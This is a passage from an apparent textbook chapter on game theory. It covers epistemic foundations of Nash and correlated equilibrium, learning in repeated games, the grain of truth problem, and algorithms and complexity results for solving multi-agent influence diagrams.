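With a third agent, these conditions are not enough. In an example adapted from Aumann and Brandenburger, Ann and Ben play matching pennies, and Cara decides whether to bet that their coins will match. Betting gives her 3 if they match and 0 if they don't, and staying out gives her 2. All three think each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but Cara also thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4. Betting is then worth 2.25 to her, so she bets. The payoffs, the conjectures and everyone's rationality can all be common knowledge. Yet the conjectures don't form a Nash equilibrium, because in an equilibrium the coins would be independent and betting would be worth only 1.5.

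For three or more agents, Aumann and Brandenburger therefore also require that the agents have a common prior and that their conjectures be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Ann's conjecture about the others must then be the same whichever action she is about to take, so under the common prior her action is no evidence about the others' actions. Since this is true of every agent, the prior treats all their actions as independent, and any two agents have the same conjecture about a third.

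The result can fail if the agents have a common prior but their conjectures are not common knowledge, even if they know each other's conjectures, know that they know them, and so on for any finite number of steps. Later authors found somewhat weaker conditions that are still sufficient, according to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023).

### Mixed strategies as beliefs

In these theorems, each agent picks a definite action, and a mixed strategy describes what the others believe about that choice, so nobody has to randomise. In the job market equilibrium where half of hard-working people go to university, the one-half can be the firm's degree of belief that a hard-working person will go. An indifferent worker then needs no reason to attend with one frequency rather than another.

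But this doesn't explain why the firm should believe exactly one half. John Harsanyi offered an explanation in 1973, now called purification. Suppose that a degree costs a hard-working person anything from 0.9 to 1.1 instead of exactly 1, with all values equally likely, and that only the worker knows the cost. Suppose also that the firm's payoff from hiring differs from the one in the table by up to 0.1 in either direction, again with all values equally likely, and that only the firm knows the difference.

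This game has an equilibrium in which hard-working people go to university if it costs them less than about 0.995, which is true of 47.7% of them. The firm hires an applicant without a degree if its private reasons don't count too strongly against hiring, which happens with probability 0.801. Almost everyone has a strict preference and nobody randomizes, but neither side can predict exactly what the other will do. If the private differences are ten times smaller, 49.8% of hard-working people go. As the differences shrink to zero, the two probabilities approach 1/2 and 4/5, the values in the original equilibrium.

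Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, every mixed equilibrium can be approximated like this. His result explains why indifferent agents would act with the right frequencies, but not how the firm learns the workers' cut-off, which it must know to choose its own.

### Can agents know each other's conjectures?

An obvious objection to Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem is that it assumes most of what it was supposed to explain. In the stag hunt, Ann had no probability for Ben hunting stag. The theorem assumes that both hunters already have such probabilities and know each other's, and shows only that these probabilities must form a Nash equilibrium.

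Aumann and Brandenburger agree that this is a strong assumption but argue that it can hold in practice. Their example is a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics about how customers bargain, and she knows them, so she knows his conjecture about her. They add that they don't want to make too much of this example. It works because the salesman's conjecture comes from experience with many earlier customers, not from reasoning.

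They also reply that they weren't trying to explain why agents act as they do. Their model describes what agents do and believe, and the theorem gives conditions under which those beliefs are in equilibrium. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help Ann decide what to do. For any Nash equilibrium, we can construct beliefs that satisfy the conditions, so Ann can't use the conditions to choose between equilibria.

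The common prior is just as hard to account for. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, points out that nobody knows how players would arrive at one before they play. He tried to derive it from the assumptions that players know each other to be rational and know that their beliefs will prove correct. He found that these assumptions can contradict each other in games with many players, though they are consistent in two-player zero-sum games. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* also finds such justifications of Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

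### Correlated equilibrium

Cara's belief that the coins would probably match was an obstacle to Nash equilibrium. Aumann had proposed in 1974 that a solution concept should allow for such correlations. His idea is easiest to see in the game of chicken, in which Ann and Ben drive towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
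| **Ann goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3, which makes the other indifferent, because swerving is worth $\tfrac23 \times 6 + \tfrac13 \times 2 = \tfrac{14}{3}$ and going straight is worth $\tfrac23 \times 7 = \tfrac{14}{3}$.

Now suppose that a device draws A, B or C with equal probability. It tells Ann only whether it drew A, and Ben only whether it drew C. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, describe this device in their account of Aumann's original example, a larger game that contains the payoffs above. Ann goes straight if she hears A, Ben goes straight if he hears C, and otherwise they swerve:

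| Draw | Ann hears | Ben hears | Ann | Ben | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | not C | goes straight | swerves | 7, 2 |
| B | not A | not C | swerves | swerves | 6, 6 |
| C | not A | C | swerves | goes straight | 2, 7 |

Each driver's expected payoff is (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5, more than the 14/3 of the mixed equilibrium. Neither has a reason to deviate. If Ann hears A, she knows that Ben will swerve, so she gets 7 by going straight and would get 6 by swerving. If she hears "not A", Ben is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so her expected payoff is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from swerving and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from going straight. The same reasoning applies to Ben with A and C exchanged.

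The signals have to be private, because if both drivers learned the draw was B, each would expect the other to swerve and would go straight to get 7 instead of 6. A signal that both can see, such as a coin toss to decide who swerves, can only switch them between Nash equilibria, and no mix of these equilibria gives both drivers more than 14/3.

In general, a probability distribution $p$ over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium if

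$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\bigr] \;\ge\; 0$$

for every agent $i$ and every pair of its actions $a_i$ and $b_i$. We can imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions from $p$ and privately recommends to each agent its own part. The inequality means that an agent who receives the recommendation $a_i$ can't gain by choosing $b_i$ instead. More elaborate signals don't make any other distributions possible.

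Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. Some correlated equilibria are better for both drivers than the one above. If the mediator tells both to swerve with probability 1/2, and recommends each of the two unequal outcomes with probability 1/4, each driver's expected payoff is 5.25. But signals can't always help. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so no player would follow a recommendation to cooperate. In two-player zero-sum games, nothing can raise both players' payoffs.

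### Adding the signals to the diagram

A MAID for chicken has two decision nodes with no arrow between them, so in the induced Bayesian network, the probability that Ann does $a$ and Ben does $b$ is the product $\sigma_A(a)\,\sigma_B(b)$. With the signals, each driver goes straight one third of the time, but they never both do. Under independent decision rules with the same frequencies, they would crash with probability 1/9, as they do in the mixed Nash equilibrium. These crashes are why that equilibrium is worth less than 5.

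To represent the correlated equilibrium, the diagram needs a chance node for the draw, with an arrow to a chance node for each driver's signal. Each signal has an arrow to that driver's decision. No arrow runs from the draw itself to either decision, because the drivers don't see it. If $s_A(d)$ and $s_B(d)$ are the signals that follow from draw $d$, the probability of the two actions is

$$P(a, b) = \sum_{d} P(d)\;\sigma_A\bigl(a \mid s_A(d)\bigr)\;\sigma_B\bigl(b \mid s_B(d)\bigr)$$

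The decision rules are still independent of each other, and the correlation comes from the draw. Following the signals is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in this larger diagram, but the drivers could also ignore the signals and play any equilibrium of the original game. So they still need to expect each other to follow the signals. Forges and Ray report that in laboratory experiments a large majority of people follow a mediator's recommendations, although it is hard to tell why.

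### Correlated equilibrium without a mediator

Aumann argued in 1987 that agents can play a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. He described the world by a set of possible states, each of which specifies everything the agents might be uncertain about, including what every agent does. Each agent has private information about the state and knows at least its own action. If the agents have a common prior over these states, and every agent maximises expected utility in every state, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. This is because an action that is best given all of an agent's information is also best on average over all the situations in which the agent takes it, which is what the inequality above requires.

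Aumann presented this as a way to reconcile equilibrium with the Bayesian view defended by Kadane and Larkey. According to *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016), his approach also yields Nash equilibrium in the special case where the common prior makes the agents' strategies independent.

This argument depends heavily on the common prior, because without it common knowledge of rationality leads only to rationalizability, which rules out nothing in chicken. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) defends correlated equilibrium with a weaker assumption about priors. It starts from the principle that rational people should not let an outsider make a guaranteed profit from them, and extends it to the players of a game as a group. But even if agents must play some correlated equilibrium, a theorist who doesn't know their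 prior can't tell which.

### Learning from repeated play

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 how experience could lead agents to an equilibrium in a game they repeat for ever. Each agent knows its own payoffs but doesn't need to know the others' payoffs or whether they are rational. It starts with a prior over the others' strategies for the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing what everyone did in each round, and maximises its expected discounted payoff.

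Suppose each agent's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. They proved that the agents eventually predict each other almost perfectly, and that their play comes as close as you like to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating.

If an agent gives the true strategies prior probability $w$, it gives every possible history at least $w$ times that history's true probability. If its predictions stayed badly wrong round after round, the probability it gives the actual history would fall below this limit. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the total prediction error has a bound proportional to $\log(1/w)$. Lowering the prior probability of the true strategies from one in a thousand to one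 in a million therefore only doubles the bound.

Suppose Ann and Ben hunt together every day, and each believes that the other either always hunts stag or always hunts hare. If both initially think the other is 90% likely to be a stag hunter, they both hunt stag every day, but if both think it is 50% likely, they both hunt hare every day. They reach an equilibrium in either case, and their priors determine which one.

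But suppose Ann starts at 0.9 and Ben at 0.5. On the first day she hunts stag and he hunts hare. She concludes that he always hunts hare, and he concludes that she always hunts stag, so on the second day both switch. Each has now done something the other thought impossible. Their priors contained no grain of truth, and they can no longer update by Bayes' rule.

Kalai and Lehrer's agents approach equilibria of the repeated game, which may have many more equilibria than a single round does. For example, patient players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can cooperate indefinitely in equilibrium if each would respond to a defection by defecting forever.

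### The grain of truth problem

To ensure a grain of truth, we could give the hunters a prior over a larger set of strategies. But the new prior leads to different best responses, which may lie outside the larger set. Adding them changes the prior again. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same set.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) restates one of Kalai and Lehrer's small solutions, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The solution is a set of strategies. Each cooperates up to some round and then defects forever, or starts defecting earlier if the opponent does, except for one that never defects first. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies does best to defect shortly before the opponent is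 likely to, which is also a strategy in the set.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 why larger sets cause trouble. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies repeatedly, and both choose their coins by fixed patterns without randomising. If Ann has learned to predict Ben, she matches his coin every time. If Ben has learned to predict Ann, he avoids matching every time. They can't both succeed, so at least one of them is using a pattern that the other's prior left out. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise the general result, in many repeated games no set of strategies can have all of these properties:

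- Agents whose priors cover the set learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as exchanging heads and tails.
- For every randomised strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomised strategy would take with at least some fixed probability.
- Each agent can find a nearly optimal strategy in the set.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a way round this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They treat agents as computer programs that try to predict each other. If each program does this by running the other, neither finishes. So they give all programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, will produce a certain output with probability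 above $p$. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to output heads than tails, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case a random answer is allowed. Randomizing also resolves Ann and Ben's circular reasoning in matching pennies. A fixed-point argument similar to Nash's shows that such an oracle exists.

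The set of strategies that programs can carry out with a given reflective oracle contains every ordinary computable strategy. It also contains optimal strategies for agents who are uncertain which member of the set the others are using. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that such an agent has a grain of truth even when it faces other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the set lacks the third property in the list. Some of its randomised strategies use the oracle in a way that no deterministic member can imitate in every round.

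According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper concentrated on agents who don't know the game and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They now prove that in a known repeated game, Bayesian agents with suitable priors over this set come to play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium. They also prove a similar result for agents who know neither the game nor each other's strategies, provided that the agents explore more than a Bayesian would. The agents can do so by Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The probability that each agent's strategy is nearly a best response then approaches 1.

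No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, though a program can make successive guesses that approach an oracle's answers. A more serious difficulty, which Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge, is that all the agents must use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and each settles in its own way what agents believe about each other when several answers are consistent. If Ann and Ben share an oracle, they have coordinated to some extent before the game starts. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture.

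### Beliefs that nobody tests

Learning corrects only the beliefs that experience can contradict. Suppose every worker goes to university because they all believe the firm would reject anyone without a degree, when in fact it would hire everyone. No one ever applies without a degree, so the workers never find out. Their average payoff is 3.5, instead of the 5 they could have had.

This is a self-confirming equilibrium. Every agent plays a best response to its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them, but an agent may still be wrong about situations that never arise. Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each strategy must be a best response to what the others would really do. In the example, an outside observer couldn't tell the two apart, because the same behaviour would result from a Nash equilibrium in which the firm really would reject applicants without a degree.

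Kalai and Lehrer proved that this is always so in repeated games in which agents know their own payoffs and see everyone's actions. Meulemans and colleagues explain that it can fail when agents must also learn their payoffs. An agent who believes that any change of strategy would be disastrous never changes, and so never discovers that it could do better. If agents also see different things, their private memories can correlate their behaviour in a way that Nash equilibrium doesn't allow, as the private signals do in chicken.

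### Agents who learn from their own choices

Kalai and Lehrer's agents form beliefs about everyone except themselves. Meulemans and colleagues study "embedded" agents, who also predict their own actions and may treat them as evidence about others. In one example, two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each thinks it may be facing a copy of itself, and if it is, its own choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

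In one of their examples, the programs play repeatedly but care only about the current round. At the start, each gives probability $\alpha$ to facing a copy, and otherwise expects a strategy drawn at random from some set. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a strategy drawn in this way would defect in all of the first $k$ rounds if its opponent did too. The programs begin to cooperate, and then cooperate for ever, as soon as

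$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1 + m_k}$$

which works out as the point where each thinks it is more likely than not to be facing a copy. If $\alpha = 0.2$, they defect until $m_k$ falls below 1/4. If it never does, they never cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in repeated games come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth and don't rule out any action in advance. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others, and what happens doesn't contradict these beliefs. They also construct a prediction method that gives such agents a grain of truth for a very wide range of possible worlds.

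Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium in this sense, but it is neither a Nash nor a correlated equilibrium. In those concepts, an agent considering defection takes the other's action as fixed, so defecting is always better. The embedded agent instead considers what it would expect the other to do if it learned that it would defect. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that defecting would not cause the other program to defect.

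### No-regret learning

Agents can also learn without any beliefs about each other. After each round, an agent can work out its regret for an action, which is how much more it would have earned on average if it had always chosen that action while the others did what they did. Under Savage's minimax regret rule, by contrast, the agent considers the worst possible case before it acts. Several simple learning rules make an agent's largest regret shrink to zero or below in the long run, whatever the others do. Under one such rule, the more an agent regrets not having used an action, the more often it chooses that action.

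Under a stronger standard, the agent asks, for every pair of actions $a$ and $b$, whether it would have done better to play $b$ every time it played $a$. If all agents reduce this kind of regret to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. This follows almost directly from the definition, because when $p$ stands for the observed frequencies, the inequality for correlated equilibrium means that no agent regrets having played $a_i$ instead of $b_i$. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a result of this kind in the 1990s. The agents need no mediator, because they can coordinate through the history they have all seen.

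The weaker standard leads to a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria. Here each agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. Forges and Ray discuss this example, in which the first payoff belongs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

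Suppose the players play top-left, middle-centre and bottom-right equally often. Each earns 4 on average, and no fixed action would have earned either more than 8/3, so neither has any regret in the weaker sense. But the row player chooses bottom a third of the time, and top is better than bottom in every column.

In two-player zero-sum games, even the weaker standard brings each agent's average behaviour close to a maximin strategy. In other games, no-regret learning guarantees less than Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Only the long-run frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria, which may be large, and the agents may keep changing what they do. But no-regret learning doesn't require a grain of truth. It also doesn't always make the agents better off. In the game above, top-left is the only correlated equilibrium, so players who meet the stronger standard end up with about 3 each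 instead of 4.

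## How equilibria are computed from the diagram

Agents who learn from repeated play reach an equilibrium slowly, if at all. With a diagram of the game, we can try to calculate one instead. Going through five cases by hand was enough for the job market game, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. The arrows of a MAID help because they show which decisions we can solve separately, and in what order.

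### Strategic relevance

Koller and Milch say that a decision $D$ strategically relies on a decision $D'$ if some rule for $D$ is optimal given one strategy profile but not given another that differs only at $D'$. $D'$ is then strategically relevant to $D$.

The relation can hold in only one direction. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two self-driving taxis that choose in turn whether to wait outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but each taxi does worse if both choose the same hotel. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped, so it can choose well without knowing the first taxi's rule. The first taxi, however, needs to know the second's rule. If the second always went to the expensive hotel, for instance, the first should go to the cheap one.

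An agent who sees another's action sometimes also needs to know the rule behind it. In the job market game, for example, the firm sees the worker's education but can't interpret it without knowing the worker's rule.

Koller and Milch found a test for relevance that uses only the arrows of the diagram. To find out whether $D$ relies on $D'$:

1. Add a dummy parent to $D'$, which stands for the choice of a decision rule there.
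2. Treat the values of $D$ and its parents as known.
3. Look for an active path from the dummy parent to a utility node that belongs to the agent who makes decision $D$ and that lies downstream of $D$.

An active path is one along which information can travel, forwards or backwards along the arrows. If the path's two arrows at a node point the same way, or both point away from the node, the node blocks the path when we know its value. If both arrows point into the node, it blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of something downstream of it. This is because two possible causes of a known effect are evidence about each other. For example, if the lawn is wet, learning that it hasn't rained makes it more likely that someone used the sprinkler.

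For the firm's decision, the path runs from the dummy parent to the worker's education, back to temperament, and on to the firm's utility. This path is active because its first two arrows meet at education, which the firm knows, and the firm doesn't know temperament. If the firm could also see temperament, the path would be blocked and the worker's rule would no longer matter to the firm. For the worker's decision, the path runs from the dummy parent to the firm's decision and then to the worker's utility. Each decision therefore relies on the other.

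If the test finds no active path, $D$ does not rely on $D'$, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If it finds one, $D$ relies on $D'$ for some probabilities and utilities, but perhaps not for those of the game being solved. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, there is an active path from each player's decision to the other's utility, yet defecting is best whatever the other player does.

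### The tree-killer example

The relevance graph of a game has one node for each decision and an arrow from each decision to those it relies on. (Some papers draw the arrows the other way.) Koller and Milch illustrate it with a dispute between neighbours. Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's garden is in the way. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he sees whether it is sick and can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a doctor came but not how healthy the tree is.

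The test gives these results:

| Decision | Relies on | Active path from the dummy parent |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: call a doctor? | nothing | none |
| Alice: build a patio? | Bob's decision | doctor ← tree sick → tree dies → Alice's utility |
| Alice: poison the tree? | Bob's decision | doctor → tree dies → Alice's utility |
| Alice: poison the tree? | her patio decision | patio → Alice's utility |

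Bob doesn't need to know whether Alice poisons trees, because he can see the tree's condition and the cause makes no difference to its chances. So we can solve his decision first, then the patio, and then the poisoning.

Suppose a poisoned tree becomes sick with probability 0.8 and any other tree with probability 0.1. A sick tree dies with probability 0.5 if a doctor treats it and 0.9 if not, and a healthy tree survives. A living tree adds 10 to Bob's payoff, and hiring the doctor subtracts 2. The patio adds 6 to Alice's payoff if it has a view and subtracts 2 if it doesn't, and poisoning the tree subtracts 1.

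- If the tree is sick, Bob expects 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from calling a doctor and 0.1 × 10 = 1 from not calling. If it is healthy, he gets 8 or 10. So he calls a doctor only if the tree is sick.
- Once this rule is in Bob's decision node, a doctor's visit tells Alice that the tree is sick. The patio is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, so she builds. If no doctor comes, the tree is healthy and the patio would be worth −2, so she doesn't.
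- With both rules in place, poisoning the tree is worth 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6 to Alice and leaving it alone is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. So she poisons it.

Every decision node now has a table, and we can compute, for example, that the tree dies with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Alice could not have decided whether to build the patio before knowing Bob's rule. If Bob never called doctors, she would learn nothing from not seeing one. A tree she had poisoned would then die with probability 0.72, and she should build because the patio's expected value would be 0.72 × 6 − 0.28 × 2 = 3.76.

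### Solving one component at a time

In many games the relevance graph contains circles, as in the job market game, and no single decision can come first. Koller and Milch's algorithm then solves groups of decisions together. The groups are the strongly connected components of the graph, which are the largest sets of decisions in which each relies on every other, either directly or through a chain. A decision that belongs to no circle is a component by itself. The steps are:

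1. Build the relevance graph and find its components.
2. Give every decision a placeholder rule that uses every action with some positive probability.
3. Choose an unsolved component that relies on no other unsolved component.
4. Treat every decision outside this component as a chance node, turn what remains into a small game tree, and find a Nash equilibrium of it.
5. Put the resulting rules into the component's decision nodes as CPDs, and return to step 3 until no component is left.

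Step 3 can always find a component, since two components that relied on each other would be a single component. The placeholder rules at unsolved decisions don't affect the result, because nothing in the current component relies on them. Finding the components takes time proportional to the size of the relevance graph, and building that graph takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes in the MAID.

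A standard solver has to find the equilibrium in step 4. With two agents, a simple method is to guess the support of each agent's strategy, which is the set of actions the agent uses with positive probability. Each agent must be indifferent between the actions in its support, so each guess gives linear equations for the probabilities. The stag hunt has only nine pairs of supports, but a game with thirty actions per agent has about $10^{18}$, so keeping the components small helps a great deal.

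The job market game gains nothing from this method, because its two decisions form a single component.

### Why the agents need to remember

The algorithm makes the rules in each component best responses, given the rules in the other components. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no agent with decisions in several components can gain by changing all of its rules at once. Koller and Milch prove that the first condition guarantees the second if every agent has perfect recall.

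Suppose Alice changes several of the rules in her strategy. With perfect recall, the last decision she changed doesn't rely on her earlier ones, because by then she knows what she did and everything she saw beforehand. The old rule is therefore still optimal there, even after the earlier changes, and she loses nothing by restoring it. The same argument applies to the last of the remaining changes, and so on until she is back to the old strategy. No step made her worse off, so the old strategy is at least as good as the new one.

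Memory matters in the earlier example, where an agent sets two switches and wants them to match, preferably with both up. If the agent can see the first switch when it sets the second, the algorithm solves the second decision first and finds that the agent should copy the first switch. The algorithm then sets the first switch to up. If the agent forgets the first setting, the best choice for each switch depends on the other, and a solver that improved one rule at a time might stop with both switches down. In the version of matching pennies where Ben forgets which side he submitted, the solver could not find an equilibrium in behavioural strategies, because none exists.

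The algorithm also works if the agents have only sufficient recall.

### The road experiment

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm in 2001 on their game about landowners along a new road. Builders extend the road from north to south, and each owner decides what to build when it reaches their land. An owner knows how suitable their own land is and what stands on the two plots immediately to the north. They care about the buildings to the north, to the south and across the road.

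Suppose there are three kinds of land and three kinds of building. With $n$ plots, the game tree has $3^{2n}$ leaves, which is 6,561 for four plots. The strategic form, a payoff table with an entry for every combination of pure strategies, is far larger. The third and fourth owners can each observe 27 different situations and have $3^{27}$ pure strategies, or more than seven trillion. Koller and Milch put the size of the table at about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. (The formula they give comes to $3^{60}$, about 4.2 × 10²⁸.)

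An owner's decision relies on the decision across the road and on the one directly to the south, but not on those to the north, which the owner can see. The components are therefore pairs of facing plots, and the algorithm works from south to north. Koller and Milch solved the small game for each pair with Gambit, a program for finding equilibria. The time grew only polynomially with the number of plots, and the algorithm solved a game with 34 owners in about 1 hour and 21 minutes. The tree for that game would have had $3^{68}$ leaves, about 3 × 10³².

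The example suits the algorithm very well because the components still contain only two decisions when the road gets longer. If all the owners cared about every plot and could see none of them, there would be a single component with $n$ decisions, and the algorithm would offer no advantage. Koller and Milch left open whether an algorithm could exploit the structure inside a component.

### PyCID and the choice of equilibrium

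Two decades later, Hammond, Fox and colleagues published a modified version of the algorithm as an open-source Python library, PyCID. PyCID draws a game's relevance graph, groups the decisions into components and solves them in order. If a component has one decision, PyCID picks the action with the highest expected utility in each situation. If it has several, PyCID converts that part of the game into a tree and passes the tree to Gambit.

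Such a tree grows exponentially with the number of variables it includes, so PyCID keeps only the decisions and what the agents observe when making them. Hammond and colleagues point out that solving a game this way never takes more computation than solving one tree for the whole game, and often takes exponentially less.

Each run of the algorithm returns one equilibrium, even if the game has many. When a component has several equilibria, which one the solver returns can change the answers for all later components. Take the stag hunt with Cara, the trader who earns 8 from stag equipment if both hunters hunt stag, 8 from hare equipment if both hunt hare, and 3 from staying at home. Ann and Ben don't care what she brings, so their decisions form a component that the algorithm solves first. Cara should then bring stag equipment if the solver returns "both hunt stag" and hare equipment if it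 returns "both hunt hare". If it returns the mixed equilibrium, she should bring stag equipment, which earns her 4.5 on average because there is a 9/16 chance that both hunt stag.

The diagram gives no reason to prefer one of these results over the others. Cara's rule depends on which equilibrium the solver finds first, though someone reading the program's output might take the rule for a consequence of the payoffs. To find the other results, we would have to repeat the later steps for every equilibrium of the hunters' component.

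### How hard a component can be

No known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time in every two-player game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The evidence comes from a problem called End of the Line, which concerns a directed graph with up to $2^n$ nodes, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Two short programs compute which node comes before and after any given node. We know one node that has an arrow out but none in, and have to find another node where a line begins or ends. There must be one, because the line from the known node can't revisit a node and will eventually run out of new ones. But following it may take exponentially many steps.

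PPAD is the class of problems that we can translate into End of the Line. A problem in this class is PPAD-complete if we can also translate End of the Line into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in the class. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) reports that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. With three or more, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational numbers, so the corresponding result is about close approximations. Every payoff table is also a MAID with one decision per agent, and Fox and colleagues conclude that finding a mixed-strategy equilibrium of a MAID is at least as hard.

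Other questions about equilibria are harder. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but some games have only one. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a second equilibrium, and also to decide whether some equilibrium gives a player at least a certain payoff. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which we can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later proved that counting the equilibria is harder still. A PyCID user who has found one equilibrium of a large component therefore has no generally efficient way to find out whether it is the only one.

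If agents forget, there may be no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde et al., 2024) proves that deciding whether a game tree has one, even approximately, is complete for a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. Confirming that one exists would require finding a suitable profile and showing that no player could do better by switching strategy, and with imperfect recall the second task can be hard too. The result holds even for two-player zero-sum games in which one player remembers everything. If both do, polynomial-time algorithms can solve these games. Fox and colleagues prove that the corresponding question for MAIDs is NEXPTIME-hard, which seems worse, but they measure time against the size of the diagram, which can be exponentially smaller than the tree.

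Fox and colleagues also identify easier cases. If no decisions rely on each other in a circle, each decision has few parents, and best responses are easy to compute, one can find a pure-strategy equilibrium in polynomial time.

Correlated equilibria are easier to find in a payoff table, because their conditions are linear inequalities. In a MAID, the number of pure strategies and the number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Fox and colleagues avoid this problem by having the mediator make each recommendation only when the agent reaches the decision, and stop advising an agent who disobeys. One can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time if the agents have sufficient recall and the diagram isn't too densely connected.

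Sometimes this also makes the agents better off. In a variant of the job market game, the worker sends one of two signals, neither of which directly affects the payoffs. A job is worth 4 to a hard worker and 6 to a lazy one. The firm gets 10 from hiring a hard worker, 0 from hiring a lazy one and 6 from rejecting either. In every ordinary correlated equilibrium the firm hires nobody, so the worker gets 0 and the firm 6. Now suppose the mediator picks a secret signal at random, reveals it only to a hard worker, and advises the firm to hire whoever sends it. A lazy worker has to guess and is right half the time. A worker who sends the right signal is therefore hard-working with probability 2/3, and hiring them is worth 20/3 to the firm, more than the 6 it gets from rejecting them. On average the worker gets 3.5 and the firm 6.5.

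### Approximate equilibria

In practice it may be enough to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. (Here all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.) Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has a simple one. Take any exact equilibrium, draw about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ actions at random from each player's strategy, where $n$ is the number of actions, and let the player choose among the drawn actions with equal probability. The expected payoffs are then likely to change very little. It is therefore enough to search through all profiles of this simple form, which takes time

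$$n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this running time is called quasi-polynomial. With $n = 1000$ actions, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, compared with $10^9$ for $n^3$ and $10^{301}$ for $2^n$.

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger values of $\varepsilon$. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of them reach about 0.31 for two players and 1/2 for three, and that the guarantee gets worse as the number of players grows.

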